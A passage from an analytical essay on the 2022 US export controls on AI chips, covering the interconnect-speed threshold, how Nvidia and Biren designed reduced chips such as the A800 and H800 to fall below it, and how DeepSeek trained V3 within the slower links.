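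Nvidia (2020) gave the A100 12 connections of a type called NVLink, each of which carries 25 GB/s in each direction:

12 × 25 × 2 = 600 GB/s

The older V100 had six connections of about the same speed, for a total of 300 GB/s. BIS set the link threshold exactly at the A100's figure, but the processing threshold 4 percent below the A100's score.

The A100 also has a PCI Express connection, the standard link between a graphics card and the rest of a computer. Nvidia's data sheet lists it at 64 GB/s, separately from the 600 GB/s for NVLink. Read literally, "all inputs and outputs" includes PCI Express, which brings the total to 664 GB/s. An A100 with one fewer NVLink connection would then have 550 GB/s from NVLink but 614 GB/s in total, so it would still need a license. Kendler called the figure "interconnect speed", which often means only the links between GPUs, so BIS may not have intended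 the literal reading.

One commenter on the October 2022 rule asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to explain how to calculate the rate. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it was keeping this parameter and had rewritten the technical notes to make it clearer. But the revised chip entry in the same document omits the parameter, and BIS announced its removal in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

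The rule did not count data going to or from "volatile memories", which lose their contents when the power goes off. A GPU's working memory is volatile, and it is much faster than the links between chips. The first A100 could exchange 1,555 GB/s with its memory, and the V100 about 900. If BIS had counted this traffic, both chips would have exceeded 600 GB/s without any links to other processors, and the second condition would have excluded few powerful GPUs from the controls.

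The rule also covered chips that are "programmable to have" the restricted rate, so any reduction in a chip's rate had to be permanent. A company could not sell ordinary A100s to China with some links switched off in software, because the buyer might switch them back on. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* quoted an Nvidia spokesperson saying the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links, "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit.

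*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that manufacturers could have sold chips with "configurable" speeds that buyers could adjust later. But the rule's words "programmable to have" seem to cover such chips. The paper also suggests that manufacturers could have understated their link speeds. This might have kept a chip formally below the threshold, since BIS relied on manufacturers' advertised figures for both link speed and processing speed. But customers read the same figures, so a manufacturer has little reason to make its product look worse.

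### What chips send each other during training

Developers divide training among chips in several ways and usually combine them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes three of these methods.

In data parallelism, each chip has a full copy of the model and processes different text. For each parameter, the chip computes a gradient, a number that indicates how to adjust that parameter. The chips then combine their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way. They need to do this only once per training step, but each time they combine gradients for every parameter in the model.

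Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer of the model across several chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's output, and the chips have to combine their parts before they can continue. In the design that Narayanan and colleagues used, the chips do this twice per layer as data moves forward through the model and twice more as gradients move back.

In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles a block of consecutive layers and passes its output to the chip with the next block. This requires much less communication than tensor parallelism. Suppose the chips process 2,000 tokens at a time and represent each token with 10,000 numbers of two bytes each. The output of a layer is then 40 megabytes. A chip in a pipeline sends this output to the next chip and later receives gradients of the same size. With tensor parallelism, the chips have to combine 40 megabytes four times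 in every layer, or 400 times in a model with 100 layers.

A pipeline leaves the later chips idle until the first results reach them, and the earlier chips idle after they finish. If a pipeline has p stages and the developer divides each batch into m portions, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful computing time. With 8 stages and 64 portions, it is 7/64, or about 11 percent. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by giving each chip several smaller blocks of layers. Two blocks per chip halve it but double the communication, so faster links help with this too.

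These methods were still in use in late 2026, along with newer ones that often need more communication. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of data parallelism in which each chip stores only a share of the parameters and collects the rest from other chips just before using them. This saves memory but requires at least 1.5 times as much communication as ordinary data parallelism.

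### How long the communication takes

Combining numbers from many chips and giving every chip the result is called an all-reduce. In the common ring method, the chips form a circle and each divides its data into n segments, where n is the number of chips. Each chip sends a segment to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After n − 1 rounds, each chip holds one segment of the final result. Another n − 1 rounds pass the finished segments around the circle. Every chip has then sent 2(n − 1) segments, so the time is:

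time = 2(n − 1)/n × S/B

S is the amount of data on each chip and B is the bandwidth in one direction. Patarasuk and Yuan, in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, proved that no method can do better on bandwidth alone. Bringing a number together from n chips takes at least n − 1 messages, and returning the result takes another n − 1. The best possible method shares these messages equally among the chips. Nvidia's software for testing GPU communication uses the same factor, according to a thread on the company's developer forum, *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*

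Suppose eight chips each have 10 gigabytes of gradients, enough for a model with 5 billion parameters at two bytes each. To combine them in an all-reduce, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 × 10 = 17.5 gigabytes. The A100's 600 GB/s is 300 GB/s in each direction, so this takes about 58 milliseconds. On a chip with 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s in each direction, it takes about 88 milliseconds.

The real times would be longer, because Patarasuk and Yuan left out the delay in starting each message and the time spent adding the numbers, and warned that both can be significant. Using more chips increases the result of the formula only slightly, since the factor rises from 1.75 for eight chips to just under 2 for a thousand. But it also adds rounds, each with its own starting delay.

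The extra 29 milliseconds may not slow training. A chip calculates gradients from the last layer of the model back to the first, so it can send the gradients for the layers it has finished while it works on the others. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter for each token. For the 5-billion-parameter model, a chip that performs 150 trillion operations per second, about half the A100's peak, needs 0.13 milliseconds per token. The all-reduce takes as long as the backward pass for about 440 tokens at 300 GB/s, or about 660 tokens at 200 GB/s. If each chip processes several thousand tokens per step, nearly all of the communication can take place during the backward pass at either speed.

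Fan and colleagues found a similar relationship for chips that collect parameters before using them. The ratio of computing time to communication time rises with the number of tokens per chip and with bandwidth, falls as the chip gets faster, and does not depend on the size of the layer. A developer with slower links can compensate by giving each chip more tokens, if there is enough memory and the batch does not become too large. A chip three times as fast as the A100, with the same links, needs three times as many tokens to hide the same communication, so a fixed limit on link speed constrains developers more as chips improve.

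Communication in tensor parallelism is harder to overlap with calculation because the next calculation needs the combined result. In the earlier example of 40 megabytes per layer, each of eight chips sends 70 megabytes per all-reduce, or 280 megabytes for the layer's four all-reduces. This takes 0.9 milliseconds at 300 GB/s and 1.4 milliseconds at 200 GB/s. A typical layer of that width has about 1.2 billion parameters, and the eight chips would need about 12 milliseconds to calculate its forward and backward passes. Cutting the link speed from 300 to 200 GB/s would therefore make calculation and communication together take a little less than 4 percent longer. The slowdown would be greater for a model with narrower layers, which do less calculation for each byte sent.

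### Links inside a server and between servers

In a large cluster, NVLink joins the GPUs inside a server, and a slower network, often InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins the servers. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes experiments on up to 32 servers with 16 V100s each. Bandwidth was 300 GB/s between GPUs inside a server, but each server had 100 GB/s to the others, or about 6 GB/s per GPU.

Developers arrange the work to suit these speeds. Narayanan and colleagues kept tensor parallelism inside servers of eight A100s and used pipeline and data parallelism between them. They achieved 52 percent of peak speed on 3,072 GPUs with a trillion-parameter model, and warned that slower links between servers would have made it harder to use so many chips. *Optimus-CC* (2023) reports that communication between servers often becomes the bottleneck in this kind of training.

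BIS did not set a separate limit for the network between servers. An A100 connects to that network through PCI Express, which carries about 31.5 GB/s each way. Removing NVLink connections does not change this speed, so a company that bought chips with slower NVLink could still connect its servers as quickly as before. The 600 GB/s condition therefore mainly affected communication inside each server, although large clusters also depend heavily on the network between servers.

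### Why a chip had to meet both conditions

Under the new entry, a chip with the H100's processing score and links totaling 599 GB/s would not have needed a license. A chip that moved data very quickly but did little calculation, such as one in a network switch, would not have needed one either.

BIS had a reasonable argument for requiring both conditions. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* interpreted the link condition as an attempt to restrict only chips meant for data centers and supercomputers. China could still buy powerful chips for individual machines, such as game consoles. This fits Kendler's statement that BIS kept the rule narrow to limit its effect on trade. If either condition alone had triggered the rule, a fast graphics card would have needed a license even if the buyer used it only for games.

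BIS ran into this problem when it dropped the link condition in 2023. It had to exempt less powerful chips that companies did not design or market for data centers, and create a notification procedure for some of the others. Even so, the new rule covered some high-performing gaming chips, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Link speed also had the advantage that an exporter could look it up, whereas what a company designed or marketed a chip for is often debatable.

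However, requiring both conditions let manufacturers choose which specification to reduce. Bringing an H100 below the 4800 threshold would have made it about 70 percent slower at every calculation. Slower links affect only communication between chips, and developers can hide much of that delay. A manufacturer that wanted to keep its Chinese customers would therefore reduce the speed of the links, as CSET notes Nvidia did. BIS concluded in 2023 that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

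In *Where the Chips Fall*, CSIS criticizes BIS for relying too much on link speed and for underestimating what a buyer could do with many weaker chips. The second criticism, however, is a reason to have a limit on link speed, though perhaps a much lower one. A buyer who replaces each fast chip with several slow ones has to move more data between chips, which takes longer over slow links.

BIS could have set the threshold at 150 GB/s, the figure it already used for the lower tier of chips. A chip just below that speed could have sent at most 75 GB/s in each direction. In the tensor parallelism example, communication would have taken 3.7 milliseconds per layer instead of 0.9, and the whole process would have been about 22 percent slower than on an A100. A graphics card with only a 64 GB/s PCI Express connection would still have been exempt. Developers could have avoided some of the slowdown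 by relying more on pipeline parallelism, but their chips would then have spent more time idle.

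## Chips built to fall below the line

Within weeks of learning about the two-part test, Nvidia was producing the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links. It confirmed the chip's existence on November 7, 2022, a month after BIS released the rule. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that at least two major Chinese server makers were already advertising it. One had previously promoted the same product with an A100.

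### The A800

A Chinese distributor's website listed the A800's chip-to-chip transfer rate as 400 GB/s, down from the A100's 600 GB/s. Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to Lenovo's products, describes this as the only difference between the two chips. The A800 therefore kept the A100's score of 4,992, above the processing threshold, and avoided the license requirement only because its transfer rate was lower.

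The new rate equals that of eight of the A100's twelve NVLink connections, at 50 GB/s each. Nvidia could have kept ten and stayed below the 600 GB/s threshold, with 500 GB/s from NVLink alone or 564 GB/s including the PCI Express connection. The company may have wanted a margin in case officials counted differently.

Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "went into production in Q3". If Nvidia meant the calendar quarter, production began before BIS had published any thresholds. If it meant its fiscal quarter, which ended on October 30, production began at most about nine weeks after the August letter. Neither leaves enough time to design a new processor, which fits with how Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the export versions, as basically identical to the originals. Nvidia could start before the October rule because the letter had already described the two-part test.

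The August letter may also explain why Nvidia reduced the link speed. Under the October rule, an A100 that ran 4 percent slower would have been legal at full link speed, and many buyers would hardly have noticed the difference. But the letter covered chips "roughly equivalent to the A100", and a chip with 96 percent of the A100's speed would surely have been covered. A chip with two thirds of the A100's link speed was easier to defend as a different product.

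Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100. He also called the slower links a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and the department declined to comment.

### The H800

Nvidia did the same to the H100. In March 2023 it said it had developed an export version, the H800, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. Nvidia cut the NVLink bandwidth from 900 GB/s in the SXM version of the H100 to 400 GB/s in the H800.

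Early coverage by Tom's Hardware gave the H800 a lower rate, 300 GB/s, because a source in the Chinese chip industry had told Reuters that Nvidia cut the rate roughly in half. That figure is half the 600 GB/s rate of the PCI Express version of the H100. The source was about right for the SXM version, since the H800's 400 GB/s is 44 percent of the H100's 900 GB/s. A data sheet from the reseller Integral System gives 400 GB/s for the PCI Express version of the H800 too.

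The table compares the SXM versions, except in the row on 64-bit speed.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak dense speed at 16 bits (TOPS) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Processing score (threshold: 4800) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| NVLink bandwidth in GB/s (threshold: 600) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Peak speed at 64 bits, PCI Express version (TOPS) | 19.5 | 19.5 | 51 | 0.8 |
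| License needed for China under the October 2022 rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The H800 had more than three times the threshold processing performance but still needed no export license. Its connections to other chips were slower relative to its computing speed than the A800's, so developers had to work harder to overlap communication with computation.

To make the H800, Nvidia also removed nearly all of the H100's ability to calculate with 64-bit numbers. Integral System lists 0.8 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the H800, against 51 trillion for the H100's tensor cores and 24 trillion for its ordinary arithmetic units. Both cards have the same memory size and bandwidth. Losing 64-bit speed hardly affects AI developers, who mostly use shorter numbers, but it makes the chip a poor choice for many scientific simulations.

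Nvidia had no reason under the new chip entry to cut the H800's 64-bit speed, since an exporter had to use whichever bit length produced the highest score. Older limits, however, did count 64-bit arithmetic. With the usual weight of 0.3, a server with eight H100 cards has an adjusted peak performance of 8 × 0.3 × 51 ≈ 122 weighted teraflops, while one with eight H800s has about 1.9. Nvidia may have wanted to avoid those limits, or the October rule's separate control on supercomputers, which also counted 64-bit speed. The cut made the H800 badly suited to nuclear weapons simulation, the military use for which BIS had given its best evidence, but the chip kept the H100's full speed on the arithmetic used in AI.

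### Biren and Alibaba

The foreign direct product rule applied to factories abroad, so Chinese companies that designed their own chips had to satisfy their manufacturer as well as the US government. The best-known case is Biren, a startup founded in Shanghai in 2019. It announced its BR100 chip in August 2022 and relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's GPUs, to manufacture it. Peddie writes in *China’s Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* that on September 9 Biren issued a press statement saying its slower chip, the BR104, had beaten Nvidia's A100 in a standard benchmark. Nvidia had received its letter from the US government two weeks earlier.

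In October TSMC stopped making Biren's chips. Data Center Knowledge's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) reports that a person familiar with the decision told Bloomberg it was connected to public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100. TSMC had not yet determined whether the chips met the thresholds. The South China Morning Post reported that Biren had already concluded they did not.

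The BR100 was far above the processing threshold. Its advertised speed of 2,048 TOPS at 8 bits gives a score of 16,384, slightly more than the H100's. Biren's case therefore depended on the links, and SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* explains what the company did about them. The BR100 had eight connections to other GPUs, which carried 512 GB/s in total, and another 128 GB/s connection using a standard called CXL, which links a chip to the server's main processor. Together these made 640 GB/s. Biren cut the eight connections to seven:

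7 × 64 + 128 = 576 GB/s

TechNode (2022), citing the Financial Times, also reported a reduction from 640 to 576 GB/s. A senior engineer at Biren told the newspaper that there were several ways to calculate the rate. Counting only links between GPUs, the original BR100 had 512 GB/s and was already legal, but the rule literally required counting every connection, so Biren had to remove one.

SemiAnalysis pointed out that the rule did not specify whether the 600 GB/s limit applied to a die (a single piece of silicon) or to a finished package. The BR100 has two dies in one package, which exchange 896 GB/s with each other. If each die counted as an "integrated circuit", this connection alone would exceed the limit, and removing other links would not help.

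SemiAnalysis argued that US officials had no way to verify that Biren had disabled the eighth link. It also wanted BIS to restrict the BR104, which contains a single die. The BR104's external connections totaled only 384 GB/s, but a Chinese packaging company might take two of these chips apart and combine the dies into a BR100. SemiAnalysis considered this entirely plausible with equipment from before 2010, though it cited no example.

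Whether a buyer can restore a disabled feature depends on how the manufacturer disabled it. Nvidia used software to block direct communication between its RTX 4090 gaming cards, and *Whack-a-Chip* reports that in 2024 a startup called Tiny Corp released modified software that unblocked it. Nvidia said that programming could not undo the reduction in the A800, which would rule out a similar fix.

Alibaba, which designs chips for its own data centers, was also reducing the performance of a design to avoid the controls, according to the people who spoke to the Financial Times. TechNode gives no figures for that chip.

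The published thresholds affected Nvidia and Biren very differently. Nvidia could interpret the rule itself and start selling, while Biren had to persuade TSMC that its chips complied. TSMC had far more to lose from breaking US export law than from dropping one startup, so even a compliant chip could be held up if its manufacturer wasn't sure.

### How well the reduced chips sold

The A800 helped Nvidia almost immediately. Nvidia said in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*, published in November 2022, that sales of alternative products into China had "largely offset" the revenue it lost to the restrictions, though it did not say how many of these products were A800s. Total revenue was $5.93 billion, almost exactly what it had forecast in August, when it warned that $400 million was at risk. But Nvidia also took a $702 million charge for excess inventory, which it blamed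 largely on weaker demand from Chinese data centers, so its business there had not fully recovered.

Demand rose sharply the next year as Chinese internet companies began building large language models. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. According to the report, as relayed in Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023), the orders included about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year at a total price of $1 billion, or about $10,000 per chip.

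By late October, Chinese companies had placed more than $5 billion in orders for 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2023). These figures come from unnamed sources, and adding them together could count some orders twice. Nvidia's own disclosures are a firmer guide to the scale. The company told investors that China and the other places affected by the controls had provided about a quarter of its data center revenue, Fortune (2023) reported that November.

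### Bunching at a threshold

Economists who study taxes call what Nvidia and Biren did bunching. Suppose a government charges $1,000 to everyone who earns $50,000 or more in a year, and nothing to anyone who earns less. A person who earns $50,300 keeps $49,300, but could keep $49,999 by working slightly less and earning $49,999. Everyone who would otherwise earn between $50,000 and about $51,000 has a reason to stay just below the line. Economists call such a jump in total tax a notch, and people cluster just below it. Economists can estimate how strongly people respond by comparing the number of people just below the line with the number they would expect there without it.

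Under the link threshold, Nvidia could sell an H100 with a link speed of 599 GB/s to an ordinary Chinese customer without a license. At 600 GB/s, it needed a license that BIS expected to refuse. As late as February 2024, Nvidia's chief financial officer said that the government had not granted the company a license to ship restricted products to China, according to Fortune. Reaching the threshold therefore meant losing nearly all the value of the Chinese market for that chip.

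The size of a notch determines how far people will move to avoid it. A $1,000 charge affects only those who would earn slightly more than the limit, because nobody gives up $10,000 of income to save $1,000. Losing all sales in China is a much larger penalty, so a company will reduce the performance of even a chip that is far above the line, provided that customers will still pay more for the reduced chip than it costs to make. This is why the threshold affected the H100, whose links were 50 percent faster than the limit, as well as the A100, whose links were exactly at it.

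A company also had to choose which of the two numbers to lower. Let v(p, b) be the price that Chinese buyers would pay for a chip with processing score p and link speed b. For the H100, Nvidia had to compare:

- v(4799, 900), with the processing score just below the line and the links intact
- v(15,824, 599), with the links just below the line and the processing intact

Buyers would pay more for a chip with slower links than for one with less computing power, because developers can work around slow links more easily. If either condition alone had triggered the license requirement, Nvidia would have had to lower both computing power and link speed, and could have charged no more than v(4799, 599), the value to buyers of a chip just below both thresholds.

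The losses from cutting either number would have been much closer for the A100, so the theory does not clearly predict which one Nvidia would cut.

The chips fit the idea of bunching only loosely. Biren removed the smallest number of links that would bring its chip under the link threshold, and ended up 4 percent below it. Nvidia's chips were a third below, although the simplest version of the theory puts them at 599 gigabytes per second. Chipmakers add and remove links in whole units, which accounts for some of the gap. Uncertainty probably accounts for more, because a seller that doesn't know exactly how officials will count has reason to stay well below the threshold. There are also far too few chips for the statistical comparison that economists make with tax returns. Nvidia's description of the A800 as a product that met the government's test is better evidence because it is direct.

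### Rules and standards

Legal scholars would call the two thresholds a rule rather than a standard. A rule settles in advance what the law forbids, such as driving faster than 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves an official or a court to decide afterwards whether someone broke it. BIS could have written a standard for chips by restricting any that were about as useful as an A100 for training AI models. The August letter, which used the phrase "roughly equivalent", was closer to a standard than the October rule was.

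Rules are easier to follow and treat similar sellers alike, but a company can obey the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose. A standard is harder to get around, but companies can't be sure what it allows, so cautious ones will give up sales that the government would have accepted. TSMC's treatment of Biren resembles the problem with standards, even though BIS had published exact numbers, because nobody had settled what the numbers applied to.

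Governments can also combine exact limits with a general rule against avoidance. Many tax systems, for example, set exact limits but let the authorities ignore arrangements made mainly to avoid tax. The 2022 chip entry had no such rule. If a chip's links ran at 400 GB/s, it made no difference under that entry whether the manufacturer had chosen that speed for engineering reasons or to stay below 600 GB/s.

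### Loophole or compliance

Nvidia maintained that it had followed the law as written. A spokesperson told Reuters in 2022 that the A800 met the government's "clear test", and another said a few months later that the 800 series was "fully compliant". The company had also disclosed its plans to investors before BIS published the rule.

Critics disagreed about who was at fault. SemiAnalysis compared the regulations to Swiss cheese and said officials had not written them well. *Whack-a-Chip* also faults BIS, saying it set the link threshold without properly considering which models developers could train on chips below it. News reports were often harder on the companies. Fortune wrote in 2023 that Nvidia had designed the 800 series to "circumvent" the rules, and in 2024 that the government had since closed a "loophole".

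Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS, put the responsibility on chipmakers in a speech at a defense conference on December 2, 2023. By then, BIS had extended the controls to the A800 and H800, and Nvidia had designed three more chips for China. *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) reports Raimondo's warning that if a company were to "redesign a chip around a particular cut line" in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would "control it the very next day". She acknowledged that some chip executives in the audience had been "a little cranky" about losing revenue, and said national security mattered more. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* reports that she also wanted industry to work from the government's security goal.

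Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines", according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). Nine days after her speech, Raimondo took a softer line in a Reuters interview carried by the Cyprus Mail (2023). She said Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China, because most would have commercial uses. She excluded the most powerful chips, which she said would let China train frontier models. She also said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told her the week before, "Tell us the rules, we'll work with you."

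Nvidia has the stronger argument on whether it complied. BIS had deliberately kept the test narrow, and selling chips that met only one condition was an obvious response. That doesn't mean BIS intended the result. The agency wanted to deny China the best chips for training AI, and the H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic performance. BIS had measured something manufacturers could give up with little loss, which was more a mistake in the rule's design than misconduct by the companies that followed it.

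Raimondo's warning in effect added a standard to the rule, since a chip below the published numbers could still become illegal if it was too useful for AI. That makes designing close to a threshold riskier. Nvidia's quarterly report of May 2023 had already warned that the government could restrict the A800, H800 and even the RTX 4090 at any time, leaving the company with inventory it could not sell. When BIS replaced the thresholds that October, Nvidia (2023) listed all three among the products that now needed a license.

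BIS had not yet acted as fast as "the very next day." It released the rule covering the A800 more than eleven months after the chip was announced. Raimondo said in the same speech that the bureau needed more money, and compared its $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets. The bureau could still act quickly against a single company, as it had with the August 2022 letters. In October 2023 the government told Nvidia that the new requirements took effect immediately for several of its chips, including the A800 and H800, instead of in mid-November.

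Buyers also have a reason to hurry when regulators threaten to tighten the threshold. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had tried to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the new rule took effect. Chips that reached China before the change could stay there, so each month BIS took to respond let Chinese companies stockpile more of them.

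## What the reduced chips could still do

Nvidia's reduced chips, such as the H800, kept their full speed at AI arithmetic, so the harm to Chinese developers depended on how much time they lost to slower links. SemiAnalysis did not account for such chips in an early analysis of the October 2022 rule, which said that large transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, "simply cannot be run efficiently on any hardware that passes the regulations".

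### Estimates of the slowdown

Reuters collected milder estimates in a story that the Taipei Times (2023) carried in May 2023. Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, a startup that helped AI models run better on limited hardware, expected the H800's slower links to slow a whole system by 10 to 30 percent. He did not explain the figure, but we can work out what it implies. The H800's links take 2.25 times as long as the H100's to move the same data (900/400). If a program running on H100s spends a share f of its time waiting for those links, then:

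time on H800s / time on H100s = 1 + 1.25f

A slowdown of 10 to 30 percent means that f is between 8 and 24 percent. That range is plausible for a developer who makes no special effort to adapt. In the earlier example of tensor parallelism, eight chips exchange 40 megabytes four times per layer. If they run at half the H100's peak speed, each layer needs about 3.6 milliseconds of calculation, plus 0.6 milliseconds of communication on H100s or 1.4 on H800s. The H800s therefore take about 18 percent longer.

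*NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100*, a news item by AleksandarK on the hardware site TechPowerUp, suggests that the A800 is up to 30 percent slower than the A100. This figure is harder to believe. The A800 does arithmetic just as fast as the A100, and its links take 1.5 times as long to transfer the same data. To lose 30 percent of its speed, a program would have to spend about 86 percent of its running time on an A100 waiting for NVLink.

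Reuters also quoted an unnamed industry source who thought slower chips would annoy Alibaba or Baidu but not stop them. If a chip took twice as long to train a model, a company would spend $20 million on training instead of $10 million. Tencent estimated that replacing its existing systems with ones using the reduced H800 chip would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four.

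People in the industry disagreed about whether the handicap would grow. Rao thought developers could work around it with better algorithms for perhaps ten years. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the gap between the Chinese and American versions would "grow quickly over time" because training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months. An unnamed chip executive said the government's problem was to find a limit that would not disrupt trade immediately but would degrade China's capability over time. On that view, 2023 was too early to judge the rule by the H800's performance.

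### How DeepSeek worked within the slower links

The best documented test came from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a large language model on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the hardware.

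DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic required.

The design also requires a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the chips had to send every token to its experts and then collect the results. Without countermeasures, this communication would have taken about as long as the calculation.

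Most of the difficulty was in the network between servers. Each GPU could send 50 GB/s to other servers through its own InfiniBand card, compared with about 160 GB/s in practice (200 GB/s nominal) over NVLink within its server. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, the token would cross the slower network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A GPU sent the token once to each server, and NVLink then carried copies to the GPUs holding the chosen experts.

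Because NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as the network, a token could reach an average of 3.2 experts per server, or about 13 in total, without extra delay. DeepSeek-V3 used eight, so NVLink had capacity to spare for this task even at its reduced speed. BIS had not separately limited connections between servers, and H100 servers with the same network cards would have had the same bottleneck there. Zhao and colleagues write that they gave each server eight of these fast cards to compensate for the reduced NVLink bandwidth.

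DeepSeek also overlapped communication between chips with calculation. It divided the model into a pipeline of 16 stages and wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which runs the forward pass for one portion of the data alongside the backward pass for another. While one portion travels to or from its experts, the chip processes the other. DualPipe feeds data into both ends of the pipeline at once, which reduces idle time but requires two copies of the model's parameters. In measurements on the full cluster, the chips still spent about 2.1 seconds of a 19.9-second training step waiting for the pipeline to fill or empty.

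DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. But tensor parallelism also reduces the memory each chip needs, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. It recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, moved some data to the servers' main memory, and stored other data at lower numerical precision. It did use tensor parallelism, across groups of four chips, when serving the model to users.

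DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. It also sent tokens to their experts in 8 bits, halving the data transferred in that step. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

Communication still took up some of the H800's computing capacity. The chip has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them to move data during training. If faster links had freed all 20, the chip would have had 18 percent more blocks for calculation. The gain from using H100s would probably have been smaller, because these blocks also handled traffic between servers.

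With all these methods, each chip performed about 385 trillion useful operations per second, or 39 percent of its 16-bit peak. It used a smaller share of its full capacity, because most of the work was done in 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is twice as high. Narayanan and colleagues had reached 52 percent on A100s, but they used 16-bit arithmetic and a different kind of model, so the difference does not measure the effect of the H800's links.

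### Training compute and cost

Developers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token: two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that each token uses count. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Zhao and colleagues estimate about 250 billion operations per token, for a total of 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Multiplying 385 trillion operations per second by the time DeepSeek's chips spent on this stage gives the same total. The six-operation formula probably gives a lower total because it leaves out part of the work of relating tokens to one another. Both totals are well below 10^25 and 10^26, which governments had already adopted as legal thresholds when DeepSeek released the model.

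The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour). The main stage took 2.664 million, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming each GPU rented for $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it is much less than the cost of developing the model.

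If Rao's range applied to DeepSeek, the same run on H100s would have taken between 2.1 and 2.5 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the slower links would have cost the company between $0.5 million and $1.3 million. Its engineers also had to spend time working around the slower links, though a company could reuse that work for later models.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better. DeepSeek used about one eleventh of the GPU-hours on a worse chip. Most of the difference comes from the models' design. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, and Zhao and colleagues put its training compute at 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times DeepSeek-V3's. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. An American developer could have adopted the same design and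 saved a similar amount of computing on unrestricted chips.

### Generating text

The links between chips can matter more when a company runs a finished model, because a mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens to experts and back in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on speed for a system in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Sending and collecting the tokens takes about 121 microseconds per layer at 50 GB/s. Two batches take turns calculating and communicating, which doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. With 61 layers, each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, so a user gets at most about 67 tokens per second.

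The same calculation for Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s in each direction, gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Both limits are theoretical. The gap mostly reflects the difference between a network and NVLink, so an H100 cluster with the same network cards would have the same limit as the H800. But the gap still supports Dally's prediction. The 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s, counting both directions together, would have kept a system like the NVL72 out of China, and a version with slower links would have lost much of its advantage.

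Chip designers could offset some of this. Ning and Wentzlaff found that a company designing chips specifically for the limits could do better than Nvidia, which had only lowered the specifications of existing chips. They studied how fast chips run language models, so their results do not show how much longer training would take. They also argued that regulators could limit architectural features so that gaming chips would be inherently poor at AI.

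### A failed threshold, higher costs or too few chips

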